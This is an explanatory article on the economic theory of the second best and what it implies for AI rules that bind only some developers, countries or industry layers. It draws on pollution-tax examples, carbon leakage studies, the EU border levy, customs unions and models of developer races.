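# The theory of the second best and partial or unilateral AI regulation

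## What the theory of the second best says

The theory of the second best is a result in welfare economics, the study of which economic arrangements leave people best off. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, economists at the London School of Economics, published it in 1956. According to the theory, if an economy has several faults and at least one cannot be fixed, fixing one of the others may leave people worse off. Writers on AI policy make similar arguments that a rule that would do good if it bound every developer or country might do harm if it binds only some.

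An outcome is efficient if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Competitive markets reach such an outcome under strict conditions, such as that prices equal the cost of making one more unit and that every cost falls on whoever causes it. The *first best* is the outcome when all the conditions hold, and economists use it as a benchmark for policies. A *distortion* is anything that keeps private choices away from the efficient ones. One kind is market power, a seller's ability to hold the price above cost. Another is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. The textbook example is factory smoke, and the usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou.

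The *second best* is the best outcome achievable when at least one of the conditions cannot be met. *Piecemeal policy* means correcting one distortion at a time while others remain. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a cook who has forgotten to buy the chocolate for a chocolate cake. The cook does better to pick another recipe than to follow the remaining steps.

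### A polluting monopolist

The economist James Buchanan made the point about pollution taxes in 1969, and a few invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose Q units of a good sell at a price of P = 10 − Q. Each unit costs its maker 2 and does 2 worth of harm to the neighbours, which nobody pays for. Welfare here means the good's value to buyers, minus the cost of making it and the harm it does. For Q units that is 6Q − Q²/2, which peaks at 18 when output is 6.

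Under competition, rival sellers push the price down to their own cost of 2. Buyers take 8 units and welfare is 16. A tax of 2 per unit, equal to the harm, lifts the price to 4, output falls to 6 and welfare rises to 18. (The tax money goes to the public, so it does not count as a loss.)

If a single seller controls the market, it stops at 4 units and charges 6, because each extra sale lowers the price of all the others. Welfare is again 16, this time because output is too low. The same tax of 2 reduces output further, to 3, and welfare falls to 13.5. Even without the tax, the monopolist's high price holds pollution below its efficient level. To raise output to the efficient 6 units, a government would have to pay the polluting monopolist a subsidy of 4 per unit.

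Most markets lie somewhere between. If each of n identical sellers picks an output while taking the others' outputs as fixed, a set-up known as Cournot competition, total output is n/(n + 1) times the competitive amount:

| Sellers | Output without tax | Output with tax of 2 | Welfare without tax | Welfare with tax of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
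| 6 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 17.2 | 17.9 |
| Full competition | 8.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 |

With three sellers, the two distortions happen to cancel exactly, and a tax can only do harm. With six, the tax makes no difference, and with seven or more it helps. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, reached a similar conclusion using a model of competition, monopoly and Cournot oligopoly. They showed that pollution taxes might still be useful where the departure from competition is small, despite the earlier finding that such taxes lower welfare under monopoly.

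The size of the harm matters as much as the number of sellers. If the harm rises from 2 to 6 per unit, even the monopolist produces too much, because the best output is now 2 and the monopolist chooses 4. A tax equal to the full harm cuts output too far, to 1, but still raises welfare from 0 to 1.5. In this market, the full tax raises welfare once the harm exceeds about 5.3 per unit. Market power is therefore a weaker argument against a corrective tax when the unpriced harm is larger.

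### The theorem and its proof

Lipsey came to the general result through work on customs unions, whose members drop tariffs on each other but keep them on everyone else. Lancaster proved it, in an afternoon by Lipsey's account. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) goes through the proof step by step.

Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts of n goods, F(x₁, …, xₙ) the welfare they yield, and Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 the limit on what the economy can produce. Write Fᵢ for the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Φᵢ for the productive capacity which that little more uses up. To maximise F within the limit, form the expression F − βΦ, where β is a multiplier that puts a price on capacity, and set its derivative with respect to each good to zero. This gives Fᵢ = βΦᵢ for every good. Dividing by the condition for good n removes β:

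Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ

The left side is the rate at which people could swap good i for good n and be no worse off. The right side is the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. In the first best, the two rates match for every pair of goods.

Next, break one of these conditions for good. Suppose that

F₁/Fₙ = k·Φ₁/Φₙ, with k ≠ 1.

If good 1 sells at a fifth above cost and good n sells at cost, k is 1.2. (Critics objected that no real monopolist keeps a constant mark-up. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, agrees, and says that the k rule was only ever an illustration.) Maximise F again with this second constraint added, under a multiplier μ of its own, and every condition picks up an extra term:

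Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βΦᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βΦₙ + μHₙ)

Hᵢ measures how a little more of good i shifts the broken condition. In full,

Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k(ΦₙΦ₁ᵢ − Φ₁Φₙᵢ)/Φₙ².

The terms with two subscripts are cross-effects. F₁ᵢ, for example, is the change in the worth of an extra unit of good 1 when people have more of good i. It tends to be positive for goods that people use together and negative for goods that replace one another. Production has cross-effects too, and the theory doesn't fix the signs of any of these effects. The old rule for good i holds only if Hᵢ/Φᵢ equals Hₙ/Φₙ, and there is no general reason to expect that.

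Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, shows how far off the old rule can be, using a case with three goods of equal weight. One has a fixed tax of 10% and another is untaxed. The best tax on the third good is then 4.6%, and abolishing any tax on it of up to 9.6% lowers welfare. If the fixed tax is 100%, that threshold rises to 61%. Abolishing the tax on the third good closes the gap between its tax rate and the untaxed good's, but widens the gap between its rate and the taxed good's.

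The theorem covers any attempt to maximise something that depends on several linked quantities, as Lipsey and Lancaster noted in passing and Wiens argues at length. It can therefore apply to safety as well as to wealth.

### "Can do harm" and "will do harm"

A partial correction can do harm, as the example of the monopolist proves. The claim that it always will is false, and the ten-seller market in the table is a counterexample.

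Lipsey and Lancaster wrote that once one condition fails, the others are "in general, no longer desirable". This is a claim about the best policy, which will usually depart from the first-best rules. A policy can fall short of the best one and still improve on doing nothing, as the tax does with ten sellers, where it raises welfare to 17.9, just short of 18. Even *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a paper hostile to the whole approach, attributes to the doctrine only the claim that there is "no assurance" of a gain from removing one violation. Anyone who claims that removing one violation will reduce welfare, rather than that it can, has to show which distortions remain, which way each one pushes, and how hard, and so does anyone who promises a gain.

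Some first-best rules also survive particular distortions. Hammond (2000), in *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem*, points out that Lipsey and Lancaster's negative result depends on what kind of distortion one assumes. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that where a government cannot redistribute through lump sums, but can tax each commodity separately, the second best still calls for efficient production. (Their proof needs some care over who receives firms' profits.)

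### When piecemeal policy is still sound

The proof depends on cross-effects, so piecemeal policy is safe where there are none. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in 1965 that the first-best rules still hold in one part of the economy if it has no externalities and its goods are neither substitutes for nor complements to goods elsewhere. Boadway and Harris, in *A Characterization of Piecemeal Second Best Policy*, later derived exact conditions for pricing in proportion to cost in some sectors while fixed distortions persist in others. Lipsey accepts the logic but doubts that it applies widely, because he knows of few if any sectors that have been shown to be separate in this way.

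Arnold Harberger offered a more practical version in 1971. A small policy change matters only through its effects on activities that are already distorted, and he thought there were usually few enough of these to manage. Lipsey replied that nearly every activity is distorted to some degree, and that how far a policy's effects spread has to be worked out case by case. That seems right, but we can still use Harberger's method to organise the search for distortions that matter.

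Another old piece of advice is to reduce the largest distortion first. This works when the distortions are taxes and all the goods are substitutes, because the best level for any one tax then lies between the highest and the lowest of the others, so lowering the highest towards the rest raises welfare. The advice can fail if the heavily taxed good is a complement to an untaxed one. Reducing a distortion too far can also undo the gain. In the example of the polluting monopolist, the mark-up is 4 and the harm is 2. A price cap that cuts the mark-up to 2 raises welfare from 16 to its peak of 18, but a cap that removes the mark-up returns welfare to 16.

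A mild policy that eases a bad distortion can also be worthwhile, because its gain is roughly proportional to its size, while the new distortion it introduces elsewhere does very little harm at first. This works only if the margin that the policy disturbs was free of distortion to begin with, and Lipsey finds it hard to name a real market like that. He is more hopeful about narrow aims, such as cutting a noxious emission by a set amount at the least cost. Economists can handle that task and check the result against measurements, which nobody can do for the welfare of a whole society.

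### Acting on little information

Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that a government with no idea of the direction of the cross-effects should follow the first-best rule anyway, which he called the theory of third best. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, sets out the argument before attacking it. Suppose that welfare falls faster and faster as a tax moves away from its best level, and that distortions elsewhere have shifted that level by 1, up or down with equal odds. If the welfare loss is the square of the distance from the best level, keeping the first-best tax leads to a loss of 1 either way. Raising the tax by 0.5 leads to a loss of 0.25 if the best level has risen and 2.25 if it has fallen. The average loss is then 1.25, so the government does better on average by keeping the first-best tax.

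Lipsey replies that this reasoning starts from a market where the first-best tax is already in force, which is rarely true in practice. From any other starting point, a government that doesn't know whether to raise or lower the tax faces the same odds, so by the same reasoning it should leave the tax alone. He also rejects the assumption that losses keep accelerating as the tax moves further from its best level. If they did, a high enough tax on peanuts would reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. But people would stop buying peanuts, so the loss curve must flatten out, and past that point a change in a random direction raises welfare on average.

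Ng argues that governments should tax heavy polluters without first mapping every link to the rest of the economy. Lipsey would tax them too. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), he says that the theorem rules out first-best rules as a guide to policy but does not imply that governments should do nothing. He thinks governments know enough to act on a smoking factory, because everyone knows it should emit less smoke. In their joint *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng accept that both theories are formally correct, but Lipsey still holds that Ng's main proposition applies only where the first-best rule is already in place.

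Whether Ng's advice works depends on where the government's uncertainty about the best tax is centred. Suppose the first-best tax is 2, the true best tax is 1 or 3 with equal odds, and the loss is the square of the distance from the true best. The average loss is then 5 with no tax and 1 with a tax of 2, so following Ng's advice reduces the average loss even when there is no tax to begin with. But a government that can place the best tax around 2 already knows a good deal, and Lipsey's point is that many governments know less. Neither argument justifies the tax on the monopolist, because there the government can see the offsetting distortion and would be choosing to ignore it.

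### The distortions in AI

Four distortions come up often in arguments about AI rules. The first is unpriced risk to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Pigou's analysis directly, arguing that market prices leave out some of AI's social costs and that a corrective tax would move the amount of AI activity towards the efficient level. The second is racing between developers, who release systems sooner or test them less than they would if they could count on their rivals to wait. The third is market power, because only a few companies, the *frontier developers*, train the most capable models. The fourth is incomplete regulation. Almost any rule is a *partial rule*, one that binds only some developers, some layers of the industry or some risks. A partial rule that one country or company adopts without matching action by others is a *unilateral rule*.

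These distortions do not all push the same way. Unpriced risk and racing both lead to too much activity or too little care, so a rule that slows developers down counters both. Market power on its own leads to too little output at too high a price, which is the argument for leaving a polluting monopolist alone. The weight of that argument depends on the size of the harm, as it did in the example, and people who expect catastrophic risks from AI will give it little. It is harder to tell which way activity outside a rule's reach pushes. *Leakage*, the increase in harmful activity that a rule causes among those it does not bind, may undo some or all of the gain. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would start with the frontier developers and add triggers to cover more developers, because capability also reaches smaller ones through copying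 and open release.

AI policy debates seldom name the theorem, even when they use similar reasoning. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) warns that an intervention which decentralises the industry may make enforcement harder. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a weak safety rule that binds only the firms adapting a general-purpose system, and finds that it can lower safety. The closest thing to an explicit borrowing is Zhang's *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), which draws on a related tradition. It accuses AI policymakers of what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana approach, which is to find a gap between the real world and an ideal one and conclude that the real one is inefficient. Demsetz objected to the use of an unrealistic standard, whereas Lipsey and Lancaster's result applies even when the standard is realistic, because it concerns the steps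 taken towards it.

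## When limits on some developers move activity to others

Whether leakage outweighs the gain from a partial rule depends mainly on two numbers. The *displacement rate*, λ, is how many units of activity uncovered developers gain for each unit that covered developers lose. The *relative harm*, ρ, is the harm per unit from uncovered developers divided by the harm per unit that covered developers caused before the rule. A unit might be a training run, an hour of computing or a user, as long as it is counted the same way for both groups.

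### A test for harmful displacement

Suppose covered developers carry out A units of activity, each doing harm h, and a rule cuts this by c units. Harm inside the rule falls by ch. Outsiders gain λc units that each do harm ρh, so harm outside rises by λρch. The change in total harm is

ch(λρ − 1)

and total harm rises if λρ is greater than 1. A rule that only cuts covered activity does more harm than good if, for example, over half the activity moves to developers who are twice as harmful.

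Most safety rules also change how covered developers work. If the rule makes each of the remaining A − c units safer by a share s, the change in total harm becomes

ch(λρ − 1) − s(A − c)h.

Suppose a rule covers 100 units of activity that cause a harm of 1 each, while each unit outside the rule causes a harm of 3. The rule cuts covered activity by 10 units, and half of that activity moves outside (λ = 0.5). Harm inside falls by 10, but the five new units outside add 15, so total harm rises by 5. If the rule also makes the remaining 90 units 10% safer, it removes another 9, and total harm falls by 4. The rule would break even if it made those 90 units about 5.6% safer.

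The size of the cut makes a large difference. Rearranging the second formula, harm rises only if λρ is greater than 1 + s(A − c)/c:

| Units cut, out of 100 | λρ needed for harm to rise, if the rule only cuts activity | λρ needed if the rest also becomes 10% safer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.2 |

So displacement is a much stronger objection to a cap or a ban than to a testing requirement that developers can meet without shrinking much. But the test assumes that outsiders stay as careful as they were, and they may not if developers are racing.

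Adding up harm in this way suits frequent, moderate harms, such as fraud or bad advice. It works less well when one catastrophe dominates, because an irreversible disaster can only happen once. Suppose each covered unit has an independent 1% chance of causing such a disaster, and each outside unit a 3% chance. With 100 covered units and none outside, the chance of disaster is 63.4%. Cutting 10 covered units and adding five outside raises it to 65.2%. The risk still rises, but by less than adding the separate risks would suggest.

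A bigger problem is that counting units is the wrong approach if nearly all the danger comes from whichever developer first builds a particular system. A hundred small projects could move abroad and make no difference, while a rule that slowed the leader just enough for a careless rival to overtake it could be disastrous even if λ were low.

### What happened with carbon

Climate economists, who have long studied this kind of displacement, report a leakage rate, which is the tonnes of emissions gained outside a policy's reach for each tonne cut inside it. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so if the unit of activity is a tonne of emissions, ρ is 1 and the leakage rate is λ. If the unit is a tonne of steel, ρ depends on how dirty foreign steelworks are, and the leakage rate is λρ. In both cases, a policy increases total emissions only if its leakage rate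 is above 100%.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. They distinguish several channels:

- Higher costs cause regulated firms to lose sales to foreign rivals, or to build their next plant abroad.
- Regulated firms burn less fossil fuel, which lowers its world price and encourages others to burn more.
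- Cleaner technology developed under the policy spreads to places without it. This cuts emissions there too, so leakage through this channel is negative.
- Changes in income alter what people buy, and studies disagree about whether this adds to leakage or reduces it.
- Activity moves within the regulated country, if the scheme covers only some firms.

The last channel is the closest match for AI rules that apply above a size threshold. Two studies in the review found that thresholds in trading schemes shift resources towards unregulated firms that pollute more.

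The leakage rates in 25 modelling studies ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. Chen and colleagues found that covering another 10% of world emissions reduces estimated leakage by about 4.7 percentage points. In one model, leakage through trade fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts. Leakage is higher when small countries act alone. Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020), in *Carbon leakage in a small open economy*, estimated a rate of around 70% for a Danish carbon tax, so each ten tonnes that Denmark cut would reduce world emissions by only about three. In one study of the American power sector cited in the review, leakage was 42% but might exceed 100% after counting extra coal exports and gas production, which would mean a net increase in emissions.

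Researchers have also looked for leakage after the fact. Three studies of international trade, which tracked the value of traded goods or the carbon emitted in making them, showed no detectable effect when pooled (0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.09). Four studies of investment found a significant shift away from regulated places, and in Europe it was stronger in industries that trade heavily or can move cheaply. Some of these studies counted foreign subsidiaries, so they show that investment moved but not how much of the emissions moved with it.

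Firms in China's pilot schemes moved investment out of the pilot regions and shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies, even though the average price was only about $5 a tonne. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, firms under the local schemes also cut emissions at sites the schemes did not cover.

The weak effect on trade may be due more to lenient policies than to industry's inability to move. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024), in *The European Union's CBAM*, point to low carbon prices in the 2000s and 2010s and to the free permits the EU gave vulnerable industries. A stricter policy could cause more leakage. Still, the possibility of leakage is not enough to justify inaction. When the Dutch government used it to defend a modest climate target in the Urgenda case, the Court of Appeal of The Hague rejected the argument because the state had not shown that leakage would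 occur.

Even with carbon, ρ can change as activity moves. *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation* (Martiradonna, 2026) models industry whose emissions per unit rise as it concentrates in one place. Suppose two regions have five units each, and emissions per unit are 1 plus a tenth of the number of units in the region. Total emissions are 15. If three units move from one region to the other, emissions rise to 16.8, although λ is 1 and the regions were equally clean at the start. A value of ρ measured before a rule may therefore be too low if the rule moves a lot of activity to one place.

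### The EU's border charge

Free permits have been the EU's main defence against leakage. The EU is gradually replacing them with the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), which charges importers for the emissions from making steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen abroad. Importers must pay for goods imported from 2026 onward by buying certificates, which go on sale in February 2027. The certificate price follows the average auction price of EU permits and was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. It was €82.32 for the third quarter, according to Crane (2026), *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*. Importers initially pay for only part of these emissions, and that part will grow as the EU phases out free permits by the end of 2034.

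The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes a year of the covered metals, fertilisers and cement. HSF Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM* explains that the EU set this threshold to keep at least 99% of the emissions from covered goods within the scheme. A threshold therefore need not cause much leakage if large importers account for nearly all the harm and small ones cannot easily take over their business.

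Firms can also avoid the charge by importing finished products instead of raw metal. On 1 December 2026, EU countries and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products containing a lot of iron, steel or aluminium, starting in 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026).

The charge does little about leakage through fuel prices. Mehling and colleagues note that it could even worsen this leakage, because it allows the EU to withdraw free permits, and energy demand may move elsewhere as fuel use becomes more expensive in Europe. They see more promise in its effect on other governments, several of which have sped up their own carbon pricing plans in response. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a safety rule for every model sold in a market, wherever its developer trained it. This would remove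 the advantage of training abroad to serve that market, but would not cover models that people use elsewhere.

### Customs unions and unilateral tariff cuts

Trade policy, where Lipsey began, provides an older example of displacement. The economist Jacob Viner showed in 1950 that removing tariffs for only some countries can shift trade to a more expensive source. Suppose a country charges a tariff of 3 per unit on a good that an outside supplier can deliver for 10 and a neighbour for 12. With the tariff, the good costs buyers 13 from the outside supplier and 15 from the neighbour, so they choose the outside supplier. The government collects 3 of the 13 they pay, so the country as a whole pays 10.

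Now the country forms a customs union with its neighbour and drops the tariff only on the neighbour's goods. Buyers switch to the neighbour's goods and pay 12. They save 1 per unit, but the government loses 3 in tariff revenue, so the country is 2 worse off on every unit it was already importing. Viner called this trade diversion.

The lower price also brings an offsetting gain, because people buy more. If demand rises steadily as the price falls from 13 to 12, each extra unit is worth on average 0.5 more than it costs. A country that used to import 100 units would need to buy another 400 to make up for the loss. The net effect is better if the neighbour's costs are closer to 10. Cheaper imports may also replace domestic production that costs more than 12, which is a further gain.

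Dropping the tariff for everyone avoids the problem. Buyers then pay the outside supplier 10, and the tariff revenue the government loses on existing imports goes to them. The country also gains on any extra imports, whether or not other countries lower their own tariffs. Suranovic, in *The Theory of the Second-Best*, says free trade is the best policy for a small, competitive economy with no other distortions. A large country may do better with a tariff, because its purchases affect world prices. If there is a distortion at home, a tariff can sometimes help, but a domestic policy aimed directly at the distortion is usually better.

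A partial AI rule can divert customers much as a tariff on only some suppliers does. If a covered developer can provide a service for 10 but must spend another 3 on compliance, an exempt rival who charges 12 will win the business. Unlike a tariff, which only moves money to the government, compliance spending may improve safety. The diversion wastes resources, and whether it is also dangerous depends on how much less careful the exempt rival is.

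Unilateral tariff cuts work without foreign cooperation because the benefits arrive at home. The same is true of AI rules that protect a country's own residents, for instance from dangerous medical advice given by a chatbot. The country can gain even if the developer sells the same chatbot unchanged elsewhere. But rules that apply only at home cannot protect a country from a catastrophe that would cross borders.

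### Can AI companies leave?

People often warn that strict rules will drive AI companies abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues in detail that the American government could stop them. It considers a company that wants to escape US control altogether and so would have to move its chips, staff, money and models.

The president can use export controls to stop a frontier company from moving its chips abroad, because moving them counts as an export even without a sale. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can also block transactions that involve foreign interests, after declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. The company couldn't realistically leave in secret, because it would need to move millions of chips and smugglers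 typically move a few thousand at a time.

Redwood Research concludes that companies cannot credibly threaten to leave the US to prevent regulation. A company could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but most of the large cloud companies' AI data centres are in the US, and the US government could press chipmakers not to supply replacement chips. The company would also lose its American investors and any bank that wants to do business in the US.

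This is a good argument that λ from relocation by the leading American companies is low, provided that the government wants to keep them. But the president's export powers would not stop a company from moving between US states, and most other governments have no comparable control over the chip supply. A foreign rival can also expand without any company leaving the US.

### Data centres, cloud customers and users

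A data centre is hard to move, but a company can choose where to build the next one, so investment could move well before existing activity does, as with carbon. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to "shop" for places with lower taxes, including abroad. Virginia has approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Ohio, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of their contracted power capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. These terms discourage operators from leaving once they have signed, but may deter others from signing.

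Bitcoin mining is an extreme case because it needs little besides specialised computers and cheap power. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies several cases where a ban leads to higher total emissions, which means a leakage rate above 100%. Frontier AI training is less mobile because it depends on large clusters of scarce chips.

Cloud customers, who rent computing over the internet, can move more easily than cloud companies can. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. One objection to such rules is that customers will switch to foreign providers, and the US will see less of what they do. How many would switch depends on whether foreign providers have enough advanced chips and how much trouble the checks cause. Customers with something to hide have the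 most reason to switch, so the activity that moves may be more harmful than average.

Users can switch most easily. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered, and that the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose.

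This suggests that many people kept using ChatGPT by another route. If so, the block moved little activity to less careful developers. But the study measured programming, not AI use, so it does not give a value for λ. It also dates from when ChatGPT had few close substitutes. Users today can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of the strongest come from Chinese companies. The closer open-weight models are to the best closed models for a given task, the higher λ is likely to be for a rule that restricts only closed models.

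Governments could respond by agreeing on common rules, because wider coverage reduces leakage in the carbon models. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure to harmonise within clubs of countries with similar interests, since companies can pick the most lenient rules when each country sets its own. But competition over AI also pulls countries towards isolation.

### Why relative harm is disputed

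AI has no unit of harm equivalent to the tonne of carbon. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for the computing used in high-stakes training runs, because regulators can measure computing much as they measure emissions. He concedes that "compute is not harm", and would require developers with weaker safeguards to hold more permits for the same amount of computing. In effect, the regulator would have to estimate each developer's relative harm. Developers might also split up their training runs to stay below the permit threshold.

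Some people expect ρ to be well above 1 because outsiders may test their models less or guard them poorly against theft, and because some outsiders publish model weights, which nobody can then recall. But outsiders may also have less capable models and fewer users, which would lower ρ. The value of ρ can also differ between risks. For example, moving activity to open-weight models might make it easier for criminals to misuse AI but harder for one company to gain too much power.

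No AI safety rule has an accepted estimate of λ or ρ, but the test can still show what must be true for a rule to backfire. If 30% of the lost activity moves to outsiders, a rule that only cuts activity raises total harm when outsiders are more than about 3.3 times as harmful per unit of activity. If 70% moves, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times.

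## How rivals and business partners respond to a partial rule

The λρ test assumes that companies outside a rule stay as careful as they were before it, but they often have reasons to change. A supplier may leave safety work to a customer that the rule binds, and a rival may speed up or slow down when the rule holds back a competitor. Similar shifts can happen inside one company if a rule covers only some of the risks the company creates.

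### Rules for one layer of the industry

Many AI products pass through two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a use such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model this chain as a game with four steps:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
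2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds some safety into the model, or walks away.
4. The specialist adds more, or walks away.

In the simplest version, buyers pay only for safety. Let x be the safety the developer builds in and y the safety the specialist adds, so the product's final safety is x + y. Suppose revenue is also x + y, the companies share it equally, and their work costs them x² and y² respectively. The developer's profit is then (x + y)/2 − x² and the specialist's is (x + y)/2 − y².

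With no rule, each company stops at 0.25, where the cost of a little more safety equals its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. Both would earn more if they each chose 0.5, but there is already a distortion before the regulator acts, because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work and gets only half of the revenue it brings in.

Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the finished product, which binds only the specialist. Before the rule, if the developer had invested nothing, the product's safety would have been 0.25, because the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does. Under the rule, the specialist would have to supply the whole 0.49. It is just willing to, since its revenue of 0.245 slightly exceeds its cost of 0.2401. The developer can now earn 0.245 without investing anything, more than the 0.1875 it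 earned before the rule, so it cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0 and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

A developer that does nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. Every specialist-only floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore reduces safety, with the largest drop, a quarter, at the bottom of that range. Floors below 0.375 have no effect.

| Floor | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
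|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

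A specialist-only floor above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this model, because any product that reaches the market must be safer than before. If the floor is above 2, the companies give up on the product. A strict floor of this kind shifts profit to the developer, which does just enough to keep the specialist in business. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer rules that bind only their customers.

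With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this just by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would gain by doing less than it promised, which the rule prevents.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that some weak specialist-only floor backfires under any revenue split that gives each company a share. With a floor just below the unregulated level, the developer loses almost no revenue by switching to the minimum and saves a substantial cost. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes a larger share. In the example above, it runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the developer gets a fifth of the revenue, and from about 0.3 to 0.5 if it gets four-fifths. In the paper's own worked case, the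 companies can renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The developer's share rises to 88%, and the floor of 0.49 still lowers safety to 0.49.

The same thing happened when the model included performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a single floor on all of them lowered safety in two of the three uses and in total. This is difficult for regulators because a floor that is strict for one use of AI may be weak for another. Adding a floor for the developer avoided the problem.

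The economic model depends heavily on the assumption that buyers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would provide any without a rule, and a floor could not make things worse. Backfiring is therefore a more serious worry for qualities that customers notice, such as a medical tool's reliability, than for dangers to strangers, where the case for regulation is usually strongest. The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out, which is unrealistic for some safety work, such as guarding the original AI model against theft.

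### Rivals in a race

Whether rivals exploit a company's restraint depends partly on who suffers when something goes wrong. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two companies racing for a large prize, where the company that takes the risk bears the harm. An unsafe company moves s times as fast as a safe one, but loses everything with probability p.

If both are safe, they share the prize at normal speed. If both are unsafe, they get there s times sooner but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for the pair if 1 > s(1 − p), or

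p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe company that faces a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose companies copy whichever approach earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe company gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, scaled by s(1 − p). Safety spreads only if 1/2 > (3/2)s(1 − p), or

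p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for accident risk are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where both companies would be better off if both were safe but end up unsafe. They argue that regulation helps only there. Above 78%, companies are careful anyway, and below 33%, the racers gain more from speed than they lose from accidents. This comparison counts only the racers' gains and losses, so it does not show that bystanders are better off. In the dilemma zone, a rule that binds only one of two companies raises the other's chance of winning and leaves its risk unchanged.

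Incentives change when one firm's catastrophe would harm every firm. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI, once built, is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because dropping out would give up the chance to win without protecting them from a rival's catastrophe.

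In this setting, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. A law may make such a commitment credible more easily than a promise would.

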